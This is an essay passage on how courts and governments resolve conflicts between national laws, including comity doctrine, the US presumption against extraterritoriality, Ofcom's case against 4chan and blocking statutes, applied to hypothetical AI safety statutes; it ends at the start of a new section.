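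The outcome would probably depend on what happens after the laboratory tests the model. If the rule only delays the Vermont launch, it barely interferes with Korean policy and seems reasonable. But suppose the laboratory finds a problem and Vermont requires the company to retrain the model. Unless the company maintains a separate version, all six million users get the retrained model, and a rule made for 600 of them determines what the rest can use. A judge would then have a much better reason to decline to apply the rule. The true-conflict test treats these two situations alike as long as Korean law allows the retraining, whereas the factors let a court consider the difference.

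The example is fairly simple because the company does everything in Seoul. Now suppose it trains the model on rented computers in Japan and answers American users from Virginia or Ireland, depending on which data centre has spare capacity. A man in Vermont uses the model's answers to poison people in Montreal. The first factor in section 403(2) is the link between "the activity" and the regulating country's territory, but the activity could be the training in Japan, the computation in Virginia or Ireland, or the man's use of the answers in Vermont. *Timberlane*'s comparison between conduct in the United States and conduct abroad has the same problem, because the company's conduct in answering the man would take place in Ireland if the Virginia data centre was full.

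*Maxwell* suggests a partial solution. The $30 million paid to Barclays passed through the bank's New York branch, but the Second Circuit gave this little weight because all the bank's dollar payments did. A judge could likewise treat the choice of data centre as a technical detail and weak evidence of which country has an interest in the dispute. The company's nationality, main place of business and knowledge of its customers would still count, since they do not depend on where the computers are.

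The effects are harder to deal with. Canada suffered the harm and may have the strongest interest, but the case is about whether to apply Vermont's rule. The judge could find Vermont's interest weaker than Korea's but stronger than Ireland's. *Timberlane* and the Restatement mention other nations in the plural, but their methods work best when a court is choosing between two. With five countries involved, a judge could conclude that Vermont should give way without knowing which of the others should regulate instead.

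### Can judges compare the factors fairly?

Critics object that the factors have no common scale. A judge in the Vermont case would have to weigh Korean nationality against the safety of 600 people, and two careful judges could disagree without either making a mistake. Childress says the main worry about comity is that its vagueness lets courts disguise complex political decisions as legal ones.

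The Ninth Circuit anticipated part of this objection in a footnote to *Timberlane*. Under that footnote, a judge compares only how involved each country is in the particular dispute and does not decide whether a foreign policy is wise or valid, because "the legitimacy of each nation's interests is assumed". That is a good answer to the charge of meddling in politics, at least for *Timberlane*'s own list of factors, but it is less convincing for the Restatement's list, which includes how widely other countries accept that a regulation is desirable. Even comparing involvement requires the judge to add up different kinds of connection.

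The lists also mix different questions. Weingarten reports a criticism by the legal scholars Samuel Estreicher and Thomas Lee that nationality bears on how far a statute should reach, while reciprocity between courts bears on whether to leave a case to a foreign court. Remedies abroad also belong to the second question. A Vermonter's ability to complain to a Korean regulator may be a reason to send the dispute to Korea, but it is little evidence of what Vermont's legislature meant.

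Weingarten proposes ranking the factors. Intent to harm American commerce and the foreseeability of that harm would matter most, the relative importance of conduct in the United States and abroad would serve as a tie-breaker, and everything else would rank lower. This would make antitrust cases easier to predict. It might make AI cases too predictable, because a company that offers a model worldwide can nearly always foresee effects in America. If foreseeability dominated, US law would usually apply, and the weighing would add little to the effects test, which the *Timberlane* court found incomplete.

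Defenders of weighing can fairly say that many cases are lopsided. In *Maxwell*, almost every connection that mattered was to England, so the judges did not need to weigh precisely. They still conceded that their method lacked the "commercial predictability that might eventually be achieved through uniform rules". Childress and Silberman describe a general movement in US law from flexible standards towards rules, but add that rules often need refinements that make them look like standards again. The gap in predictability between rules and weighing may therefore be smaller than it seems. But AI services tend to have connections spread over many countries, and weighing is least predictable in such cases.

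Critics also suspect that judges favour their own country's law. *Timberlane* itself contains some evidence for this. The Ninth Circuit noted that the Department of Justice had filed some 248 antitrust cases involving foreign trade by May 1973 and had lost none on the ground that the conduct lay beyond the reach of US law. But these figures predate the court's adoption of its list of factors, and the government presumably avoided its weakest cases.

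The later record is more mixed. US courts declined to apply US law in *Maxwell*, in the vitamin C case and eventually in *Timberlane*. *Maxwell* is weak evidence of impartiality because most of the creditors who lost out were not American. The vitamin C decision is stronger evidence because American buyers lost the judgment they had won at trial. The European Court of Justice has shown similar restraint. Childress and Silberman describe a 2019 case in which the French data protection authority had ordered Google to remove certain search results worldwide. The court refused to extend the duty to sites outside the European Union, noting that many other countries do not recognise a right to have such results removed.

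Childress wants courts to rely more on what governments themselves say about their interests, for example in briefs. Judges would then be better informed about a foreign policy and less likely to overlook it. In the Vermont case, Korea could explain whether it had chosen internal assessments deliberately or had not considered outside testing. Britain filed such a brief in *Hartford Fire*, but the strength of its interest did not affect the result because the majority never weighed the two countries' interests.

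## The view that the question is how far a statute was meant to reach

Judges can also use comity as a guide to reading statutes. On this view, a court decides whether the legislature meant a law to cover a given kind of conduct abroad, not whether to excuse a particular defendant from a law that covers it. The court assumes that legislators normally leave other countries room to make their own rules. Its answer applies to everyone in the same position, including companies that could easily have obeyed both countries' laws.

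Scalia's dissent in *Hartford Fire* treated comity as a question of how far Congress meant a statute to reach, and he used a list of factors to answer it. Since 2004 the Supreme Court has relied more on general rules.

### The foreign vitamin buyers

In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S. A.* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a worldwide agreement among vitamin makers to raise prices. Five distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued under the Sherman Act, although they had bought their vitamins entirely outside US commerce. They relied on the 1982 statute that limits the act's reach over foreign trade but still applies it to foreign conduct whose effect on American commerce "gives rise to a claim". The cartel had raised American prices, so American buyers had a claim. The distributors argued that this was enough because the statute required only "a claim", not necessarily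 their own.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, accepted that this might be the more natural reading. The Court still rejected it, without dissent, because it ordinarily reads ambiguous statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with other countries' authority. Breyer thought it reasonable to apply US law to a foreign cartel that harms Americans, but saw no good reason to apply it when the plaintiff was harmed abroad and that harm did not depend on any effect in the United States. Germany, Canada and other governments had argued that triple damages would undercut their own remedies and make companies less willing to confess to their authorities in return for amnesty.

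Comity limited the Sherman Act here even though there was no true conflict, and Souter joined the opinion.

The distributors also suggested that courts could handle comity case by case. The Supreme Court called this "too complex to prove workable", because judges would have to compare American and foreign law on everything from patent licences to joint ventures, and the delays could themselves disrupt foreign enforcement. This is a strong argument for settling the statute's reach by interpretation. But the Court was choosing a general limit for one type of claim and did not forbid judges to weigh interests in other cases. The Second Circuit weighed them in the vitamin C case seventeen years later.

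A similar claim could arise over AI. Suppose a US statute gives damages to "any person" harmed by an unsafe model, and the same model injures one user in Ohio and another in Quito. A court following *Empagran* would probably not let the user in Quito sue under the statute. That user could argue that the injuries are connected because both came from the same weights. The vitamin distributors made a comparable argument, that the cartel could not have kept prices high abroad without also keeping them high in America, because vitamins are easy to ship. The Supreme Court left that argument for the lower court. The AI user's argument looks weaker, because the injury in Ohio did not cause the one in Quito.

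### The presumption against extraterritoriality

*Empagran* concerned an ambiguous statute that dealt with foreign trade. Many statutes do not mention foreign conduct, and for these the Court uses the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that a US statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

The modern version comes from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd.* (2010). National Australia Bank had bought HomeSide, a Florida company that collected mortgage payments. In 2001 the bank wrote down HomeSide's value by $2.2 billion, and its own share price slumped. Australians who had bought the bank's shares on foreign exchanges sued in New York under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which prohibits fraud in securities sales. They alleged that HomeSide's executives had manipulated the company's financial models.

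For decades, lower courts had decided such cases by asking what Congress would have wanted if it had thought about foreign frauds. They considered how much of the conduct took place in the United States and how strongly the fraud affected American investors. Scalia, now writing for the majority, dismissed this as "judicial-speculation-made-law". He wrote that courts should conclude that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does, whether or not it might conflict with a foreign law.

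The Australians replied that the deception had taken place in Florida, so they sought only a domestic application of the law. Scalia answered that most cases have some contact with the United States, and that the presumption would be a "craven watchdog" if any domestic activity could defeat it. The Court therefore looked for the section's "focus", or Congress's main concern, and decided that it was the purchase and sale of securities. The sales had occurred abroad, so the Australians lost.

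*RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016) turned this reasoning into a test with two steps:

1. The court asks whether the statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If it does, it applies there within whatever limits Congress set.
2. If it does not, the court identifies the statute's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus occurred in the United States.

The European Community sued the cigarette company RJR Nabisco under RICO, the US racketeering statute, for allegedly helping to launder drug money through cigarette purchases. As Transnational Litigation Blog explains, RICO does not expressly mention foreign conduct, but it builds on crimes defined in other statutes, some of which do. One covers money laundering abroad by US nationals. All seven justices who took part agreed that RICO's criminal provisions reach abroad as far as the underlying crimes do. But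 the Court held, by four votes to three, that private plaintiffs can recover only for injuries suffered in the United States. An AI statute could likewise let the government prosecute a foreign provider for conduct over which foreign users could not sue.

The Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's current summary of the field, also treats comity as a matter of interpretation. Section 404 sets out the presumption against extraterritoriality. Section 405 allows courts to read further limits into a federal statute as a matter of prescriptive comity if those limits fit its text, history and purpose, but it does not give judges general discretion to set aside a statute that applies. Under a comment to section 404, quoted by Transnational Litigation Blog, the presumption does not apply to provisions that give federal courts the power to hear cases. Without that exception, a court could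 find that Congress meant a law to apply abroad and still have to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction.

### Finding the focus

The focus often decides the case, but Congress rarely identifies it. In *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp.* (2018), the owner of patents on equipment for surveying the ocean floor sued a competitor that had shipped components from the United States for use abroad. The Supreme Court found that the focus of the relevant patent provision was the act of supplying components from the United States. This made the case domestic, so the owner could recover profits it had lost abroad. Colangelo (2022) objects in *Extraterritoriality and Conflict of Laws* that the Court did not consider the interests of the countries where the harm occurred.

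Five years later the justices disagreed about how to treat harm in the United States caused by a defendant acting elsewhere. In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), a jury had awarded an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment about $96 million against European companies that sold their own products under its brand. Only 3 percent of the sales were destined for the United States, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct*.

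All nine justices agreed that the award could not stand, but they split five to four on the test. The trademark statute prohibits using a protected mark "in commerce" in a way likely to confuse people. Justice Samuel Alito's majority held that the use in commerce had to occur in the United States. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and three colleagues thought the statute's focus was consumer confusion, so likely confusion in the United States would be enough wherever the seller had acted.

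Alito worried that using a mark in one country often has effects in many others, and that the trademark system would collapse if enough countries regulated based on those effects. That concern applies at least as strongly to an AI service available worldwide. William Dodge, who wrote the blog's account and had filed a brief supporting Sotomayor's position, objects that the Court had looked only at where the injury occurred in *RJR Nabisco*. He argues in a later post on Transnational Litigation Blog that requiring domestic conduct can exclude cases Congress wanted to reach, especially when it was concerned about harmful effects.

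The Court used the presumption differently in *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (June 2026), which concerned a statute that allows anyone who "arrives in the United States" to apply for asylum. The justices held, six to three, that the statute did not cover people who were still in Mexico when US officers stopped them. Alito relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words, but added that the presumption would "tip the scale" in any case. He acknowledged that it served "a somewhat different purpose" here, because it helped the Court choose between two readings of a phrase. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Immigration and Citizenship*, Sotomayor objected that the case was "far afield" from the earlier ones because it concerned the conduct of US officers. The center had filed a brief against the government's use of the presumption.

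*Al Otro Lado* leaves the two-step test in place, but it gives foreign AI providers another argument. If a statute covered models "made available in the United States", a provider could argue that an American who finds its Norwegian website has, in effect, gone abroad to use the model. The ordinary meaning of the phrase would probably defeat that argument, though a vaguer phrase might not.

### One AI statute in three wordings

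Suppose Congress wants to stop AI models from giving dangerous medical advice and designs a safety test for them. Its statute does not mention foreign providers. A Norwegian company trains a model in Norway without running the test and serves it from computers in Singapore. The model tells a man in Ohio that he can safely take two drugs together, and he ends up in hospital. Congress might have written any of these rules:

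- **Training:** nobody may train a model without running the test.
- **Offering:** nobody may offer an untested model to the public.
- **Harm:** a provider must compensate anyone injured by an untested model's output.

Even if each rule allows injured people to sue, the man will almost certainly lose under the training rule. The company trained the model in Norway, and his injury in Ohio does not change that. He would fare no better if the statute covered "interstate and foreign commerce", because the Court held in both *Morrison* and *Abitron* that such general language does not overcome the presumption.

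The offering rule gives him a better chance. If the company advertised to Americans and billed his Ohio address, a court would probably find that it had offered the model in the United States. EAPIL's *SCOTUS Holds that Lanham Act Does Not Apply to Trademark Infringement Abroad* (2023) notes that nobody in *Abitron* disputed that the trademark statute applied to products sold directly into the country. EAPIL finds it less clear whether the statute applies when a company markets products to American buyers but delivers them abroad.

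An AI subscription raises the same difficulty. The man might have opened his account while working in Oslo and kept using it after moving home. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson discussed a similar problem in *Abitron*, using the example of American students who buy handbags in Germany whose name resembles an American brand, then resell them at home. She thought the resale would bring the mark into American commerce. The AI company's connection is closer, since it keeps supplying the service itself. But a court might borrow a rule from securities law. Childress (2017), in *International Conflict of Laws and the New Conflicts Restatement*, cites a Second Circuit decision that treats a sale as domestic if the parties become irrevocably bound in the United States or title passes there. A provider could then try to write its terms of service so that every contract became binding in Norway.

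The harm rule is the hardest to predict. *RJR Nabisco* suggests that an injury in Ohio is enough, and so would Sotomayor's approach in *Abitron*. Alito's majority would look for the conduct relevant to the rule's focus, which might be the delivery of the answer. A court could place that in Singapore, where the computers produced the answer, or in Ohio, where the man read it. The man could argue that *Abitron* depended on a statute that prohibited a specific act, whereas this rule is about injury. That argument seems good, but the Court has not ruled on it.

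The results change again if the company trains the model or runs its servers in the United States and the other two elements are abroad:

| Rule | Only training in the US | Only servers in the US | Only the user in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Offering | Probably does not apply | Unclear | Probably applies if the company sought American users |
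| Harm | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | Unclear, though the user has a good argument |

The offering rule is unclear for American servers because a court might compare running them to supplying components from the United States, as in *WesternGeco*, or might treat the servers' location as a technical detail.

Congress might choose between these rules for reasons unrelated to geography. It might regulate training because inspectors can check a laboratory more easily than millions of conversations. A training rule that did not also address foreign conduct would leave Americans unprotected against models trained abroad, perhaps without Congress intending it.

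### How a case can end before true conflict

Suppose Norwegian law forbids the safety test because it uses patients' records. Under the training rule, the company could argue that there was a true conflict. But an American court would dismiss the claim against it because the statute did not cover training in Norway, so the court would not need to decide whether the conflict was real. Nobody would have to call experts on Norwegian law, and the company would win even if Norway had no rule on the subject.

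When a US statute does not mention foreign conduct, the presumption against extraterritoriality is a better defence for a foreign developer than true conflict. The presumption did not help the London reinsurers in Hartford Fire, because courts already applied the effects test to the Sherman Act, but a new AI statute would have no such precedent.

The presumption is much less useful to a Norwegian company that trains its model in Texas. The training rule would apply, and neither step of the test requires the court to consider Norwegian law. Colangelo criticizes the focus test because, once a court finds a domestic focus, US law applies "irrespective of the interests of foreign nations". He would return to an older rule that courts should read statutes consistently with international law where they can, using factors like those in section 403 of the Restatement (Third). He expects this to be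 more predictable, but the lower courts' experience with such factors in *Hartford Fire* suggests that it would not be.

But the focus test is not very predictable either. According to a Second Circuit opinion that Colangelo quotes, courts in the circuit "are not of one mind" about the focus of the mail and wire fraud statutes. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* calls the search for a focus "rather mushy" and cites law professor Lea Brilmayer for the point that the test lets judges choose which domestic contacts count. Judges applying the test don't have to compare national interests, but they still have to choose among several plausible accounts of what Congress cared about.

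### State AI laws

The federal presumption does not automatically apply to state laws. Childress explains that most courts instead use conflict-of-laws rules to choose between the laws of places connected with a dispute. Some courts also apply a state version of the presumption, especially to state statutes. Dodge, whom Colangelo quotes, thinks states do not need one because their conflict-of-laws rules already serve the same purpose.

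State law can therefore reach further abroad than federal law, which Colangelo finds paradoxical because the federal government is supposed to run foreign affairs. He cites a 1963 case in which New York's highest court applied New York law to an accident in Canada. The man in Ohio might lose under the federal training rule but win under an Ohio statute with the same wording, unless the Constitution's separate limits on state regulation prevented it. To know its exposure in the United States, a provider has to check each state's approach as well as the federal one.

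### When Congress plainly reaches abroad

Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by applying its statute to any provider, wherever established, whose model people in the United States can use. A US court would then stop at the first step, and the locations of the training and the servers would no longer matter. The EU's AI Act contains similar language.

Some questions of interpretation would remain. The Court held in *Morrison* that a provision with foreign reach extends only as far as its terms, so a clause about foreign providers in one section would not necessarily carry over to another. *RJR Nabisco* might prevent users injured abroad from suing, and *Empagran* would still apply to ambiguous wording. None of these cases would help the Norwegian company if the statute clearly required it to run the safety test.

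In a footnote to *Morrison*, Scalia wrote that if section 10(b) did apply abroad, it would cover every transnational fraud, "barring some other limitation". Childress points out that the Court has never explained what those limitations might be, and suggests they could include international law, limits on a court's power over foreign defendants, and comity. If comity is one of them, the company could seek relief by arguing that Norwegian law forbids the test, creating a true conflict. A judge who regards comity only as a guide to interpretation would have to apply the statute anyway.

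## The view that governments, not courts, should settle these conflicts

Whether a court applies a strict conflict test, weighs interests or interprets the statute, a judge makes the final decision. Some lawyers would rather leave these conflicts to governments, which can negotiate, change their laws and answer to voters. They disagree about what governments should do. One proposal would require countries to negotiate when their laws overlap, and another would have US officials advise the courts. Others want laws that protect domestic companies from foreign regulators.

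### A duty to cooperate

In *Extraterritorial Lawmaking*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) argue that countries with authority over the same conduct owe each other cooperation. They start from the principle that all countries are legally equal. Lawyers once took this to mean that only the country where something happened could regulate it, which leaves other countries unable to protect themselves when the conduct harms them. But letting every country regulate foreign conduct as it likes subjects people to the rules of governments they did not choose.

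Under this scheme, a country that wants to apply its law abroad must share information in good faith, consult the other country and negotiate. If they cannot agree, they try mediation and conciliation and, if necessary, take the dispute to an arbitrator or a court. The country where the conduct takes place should generally give way to the one that suffers the harm, but the harmed country must respect the other's right to govern itself. Countries that share a river or a fish stock already have similar duties.

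Suppose a US statute requires a French developer to test whether its model gives Spanish-speaking patients dangerous advice, while French law requires a similar test in French. The developer can run both tests, so there is no true conflict. If the two governments had to cooperate, American officials could show French officials what the French test missed. France might add questions in Spanish, and the United States might then accept the French result. The developer would run only one test, which would still protect American patients. A US court could not arrange this, because it can only apply the American requirement or set it aside.

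No company can rely on such a duty yet. Criddle and Fox-Decent acknowledge that most international lawyers share Dodge's view that comity is discretionary, but argue that this view depends on an outdated idea of sovereignty, in which a country may do whatever no rule forbids. They also concede that countries follow their model only in part and that international competition rules are mostly nonbinding. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 and €4.3 billion in 2018 under European law, and a US court found in 2024 that the company had violated American law.

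The scheme also depends on what counts as harm. A government might say that a foreign chatbot harms its people by criticising their rulers. If the developer's home country generally has to give way to the country that suffers harm, the two governments will argue about whether such criticism counts as harm. An arbitrator could reject the claim, but only if both governments had agreed to arbitration.

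Competition agencies have tried a weaker kind of cooperation. Under the 1991 agreement between the United States and the European Commission, each side notifies the other of cases that affect the other's interests and can ask it to act against conduct in its territory. Neither has to give way, and in 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's takeover of Honeywell after the US authorities had cleared it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, sets out common principles and provides for cooperation between its parties, but it has no rule for deciding whose law gives way when two national AI rules clash.

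### Advice from the executive branch

In antitrust cases, Weingarten would leave the decision to judges but have the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission give their view on whether there is a true conflict. He proposes this after concluding that the Second Circuit wrongly decided the vitamin C case, in which the Chinese government supported the exporters in court. He worries that judges in such cases have to guess at the consequences for foreign policy.

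The agencies would announce the practice in their antitrust guidelines. Weingarten prefers this to a statute because guidelines are more flexible and easier to amend. He wants judges to give the agencies' view substantial deference, but less than under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024, so stronger deference would now be hard to defend.

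The idea could work for an AI statute if the agency that enforced it adopted the same practice. Suppose American users sue a French developer for failing to keep records of its model's medical advice, and the developer says French privacy law forbids it to keep them. The agency could negotiate with the French regulator, which a judge can't easily do. It could ask whether the regulator would really punish the developer and whether it could grant an exemption. If France granted one, the conflict would disappear.

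But the agency might find or deny a conflict for its own reasons, such as to please France during trade talks, and a new administration might reverse its predecessor's position. Because guidelines are easy to amend, which Weingarten counts as an advantage, they are less useful to a company planning a launch two years ahead. Whether French law forbids the records is also a legal question, and the answer doesn't depend on American foreign policy. The agency's view deserves most weight on practical matters, such as whether France enforces its rule or would agree to a compromise.

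### 4chan and Kiwi Farms v. Ofcom

A more combative approach is to stop foreign regulators from using domestic courts against domestic companies. The leading test case concerns two American websites with no physical presence in Britain. 4chan is an anonymous message board with more than 20 million visitors a month, about 1.4 million of them in Britain, and Kiwi Farms is a smaller discussion forum.

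The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that people in Britain can use, including many based elsewhere. It requires them to deal with illegal content and keep children away from pornography. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, decided in March 2025 that the act applied to 4chan, according to *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster bedding*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Katten. Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk of illegal content and information about its worldwide revenue. Techdirt's *When Trolls Take On Tyrants* quotes a notice warning that failure to answer could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and up to two years in prison.

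4chan did not provide the information. On 27 August 2025 the two websites' owners sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington and asked the court to stop Ofcom from applying the act to them. They argued that Ofcom had violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech, and had emailed its demands when a treaty required it to use official channels. They also relied on Section 230, a US statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

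Ofcom carried on while the case was pending. It fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering, and daily penalties eventually added £6,000. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to check users' ages.

In December 2025 Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the suit. It mainly argued that, as part of the British government, it was immune from suit in the United States, just as the American communications regulator would be immune in London. It also invoked comity, saying that the websites should bring their objections before a British tribunal. It added that Kiwi Farms had no grievance because Ofcom had suspended its inquiry after the forum blocked British users. The websites replied that charging fees made Ofcom's work a commercial activity, for which US law gives foreign governments no immunity.

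Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He found that Ofcom was immune because its conduct was regulatory, not commercial. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act Enforcement*, quotes him as saying that the websites had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". The judge did not decide whether the demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

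The judge did suggest that Ofcom would have difficulty collecting the fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes passages in which he noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties. Preston Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and his tone is triumphant, but Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, has been nearly as frank. She told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. A news report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) said that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the act since March 2025. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users, and three had changed nothing. Ofcom may still try to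 have 4chan blocked in Britain, as Byrne accepts.

*Hartford Fire* had little bearing on 4chan's dispute with Ofcom. The London reinsurers asked an American court not to apply American law, whereas 4chan asked one to restrain a British regulator. Ofcom's comity argument was adjudicative, since it wanted a British tribunal to hear the dispute. Even if the true-conflict test had applied, it would not have helped 4chan, because 4chan could probably have obeyed both countries' laws. The First Amendment restricts governments and does not forbid a website from checking its users' ages or sending Ofcom a risk assessment.

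A small American AI company with no staff or assets in Britain would be in much the same position as 4chan. It could ignore a British fine and risk losing its British users. A large provider usually has offices, staff and paying customers in the countries it serves, so a foreign regulator can often collect a fine without help from an American court.

### American shield laws

The SPEECH Act, a shield law Congress passed in 2010, bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. Byrne wants to extend the idea to foreign censorship in general, through a proposal called the GRANITE Act.

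*How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, from the think tank R Street, describes and endorses the federal version. The bill would bar American courts from enforcing a foreign judgment, fine or order based on a censorship law, which it defines to include any measure that restricts or penalises expression. It would also remove the immunity that defeated 4chan's lawsuit, so a website could sue a foreign regulator, but could win only a declaration that the foreign judgment is unenforceable in the United States.

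The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It and a similar bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, were before both houses of Congress in October. On 18 November, Inserra (2026), in *The GRANITE Act*, was still describing what the GRANITE bill "would" do. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Jahangir and Jackson (2026), in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?*, report that Jim Jordan, one of the loudest congressional critics of digital regulators, will lead a smaller group of Republicans in the next House.

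State versions have not got much further. According to Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*, Byrne's model bill provided for damages of $10 million per act of foreign censorship and removed foreign governments' immunity. Wyoming legislators reduced the damages and left federal immunity in place, and the chairman of the committee handling the bill reportedly could not explain what it would then accomplish. The House voted 46–12 for the bill in February 2026, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026), but the Senate did not consider it in March. The Wyoming Legislature has a new draft for 2027. Byrne's *New Hampshire GRANITE Act filed by Rep. Calvin Beaulier* (2026) reports that a New Hampshire legislator has also filed a version.

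These bills might protect a developer from a foreign fine over a chatbot's political answers if American courts regard those answers as protected expression. A fine for failing to report a safety incident would be much harder to describe as censorship. The federal bill does cover some compelled disclosures, but only those that would chill expression and conflict with the First Amendment.

Supporters argue that American companies otherwise have no remedy at home. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* describes them as having to comply, pay or limit their business abroad. But a British parent could fairly ask why an American company should profit from British children while ignoring British rules that protect them. Other countries could copy the idea. If China refused to enforce American judgments against Chinese AI developers, an American injured by a Chinese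 model might recover nothing unless its developer had assets outside China.

A shield law of this kind does not create a true conflict, because it leaves companies free to obey the foreign law. 4chan could still send Ofcom its risk assessment if Congress passed the GRANITE Act. A law that made it illegal to send the assessment would create a true conflict.

### Conflicts that governments create on purpose

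A blocking statute forbids people to obey certain foreign laws or orders. China adopted broad rules of this kind in April 2026, with immediate effect. They allow the government to act against foreign measures that it considers illegal under international law and harmful to China's interests or its citizens and organisations. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes them as mostly organising and expanding tools China had developed since 2020, including earlier blocking rules.

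China soon used the new rules against the European Union. The European Commission was investigating the Chinese online retailer JD.com's proposed takeover of the German retailer Ceconomy. According to *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, China's Ministry of Justice objected that the Commission had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China. On 19 August the ministry forbade any organisation or individual to carry out or help with the Commission's measures. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) describes a similar finding in May about a European investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners.

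The JD.com order shows how a government can create a true conflict. Before the order, JD.com could have legally given the Commission the documents even if Beijing disliked the investigation, provided no other Chinese law prohibited disclosure. Once the order was in force, handing them over would break Chinese law, and withholding them could break European law.

Suppose the United States required every AI provider with American users to hand over its safety test records, and a Chinese provider kept its records in Shanghai. A Chinese order forbidding the disclosure would create a true conflict under *Hartford Fire*, even if China had issued it only to defeat the American rule.

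Companies already face this risk with sanctions and export controls. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports China's first blocking order against US sanctions. In November 2026, American agencies warned that China could penalise companies for following US sanctions and export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks* (2026).

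AI hardware could be the next source of conflict. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology that requires export licences for advanced chips shipped to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson calling the restrictions "long-arm jurisdiction", which the April rules are meant to address. If China forbade companies to help enforce the American rule, a data centre operator in Malaysia with a branch in Shanghai might have to choose between its supply of chips and its Chinese business.

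American courts have dealt with blocking statutes mostly in disputes over evidence, and have not been very deferential to them. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued two aircraft makers owned by the French state. The companies resisted the plaintiffs' requests, partly because a French statute made it a crime to supply evidence for foreign proceedings. The Supreme Court held that such a statute does not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. A judge should consider the foreign country's interest in keeping particular material secret, but need not obey a general ban.

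Courts also consider whether a party acted in good faith. In the 1958 case about documents in Switzerland, the Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of the Swiss company's suit because the company had genuinely tried to produce them. The Court indicated that a party that had deliberately arranged for foreign law to block production might fare worse. An AI provider that lobbied Beijing for a blocking order would run that risk. Foreign prohibitions did not stop the American proceedings in *Laker* or *In re Sealed Case*.

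The vitamin C exporters did better, but the Chinese rules in their case governed how they sold vitamins and were not a response to an American lawsuit. If China issued an order aimed at a particular American AI statute, a US court would probably find a true conflict and then give the order little weight against American interests. No court appears to have decided such a case.

The Chinese rules are also hard to plan around. The European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised their "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", according to the South China Morning Post's *How China reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*. A provider might design its record-keeping to satisfy both countries, only for a new order to make that impossible.

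### Would governments do any better?

The obvious objection is that governments are slow. Ofcom first pursued 4chan in March 2025, and Britain and the United States had still not settled the underlying disagreement by October 2026. An AI provider might release several models in that time and would have to decide which rules to follow for each one.

Settlements between governments also tend to favour powerful countries. The United States can impose conditions on data centres in Malaysia because they need American chips, but Malaysia has no comparable leverage over data centres in Virginia. R Street uses the same logic against Wyoming's bill, arguing that no single state could deter the European Commission and only Congress has enough diplomatic weight.

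Defenders can reply that courts have similar faults. Weingarten notes that the vitamin C litigation ended nearly two decades after the first American buyers sued. Power affects litigation as well, because foreign companies often obey American judgments to keep their American customers. While a court decides one dispute at a time, an agreement between governments can cover every provider, including small ones that cannot afford to sue.

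This reply addresses the concern about speed well, but the concern about power less well. A Malaysian company in an American court can insist that the judge apply published rules and give reasons. Its government can demand neither in a trade negotiation. Criddle and Fox-Decent try to solve this imbalance with a process that treats both countries as equals and ends in arbitration if necessary, but the most powerful countries have the least reason to accept it.

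Courts will have to keep deciding cases until governments agree on a treaty, because a judge cannot make an injured user wait for one. Weingarten's proposal is the easiest to adopt because it needs no foreign government's consent. Shield laws and blocking orders may protect a company at home, but they don't resolve the disagreement between the two countries.

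## Whether AI laws now command what another country forbids

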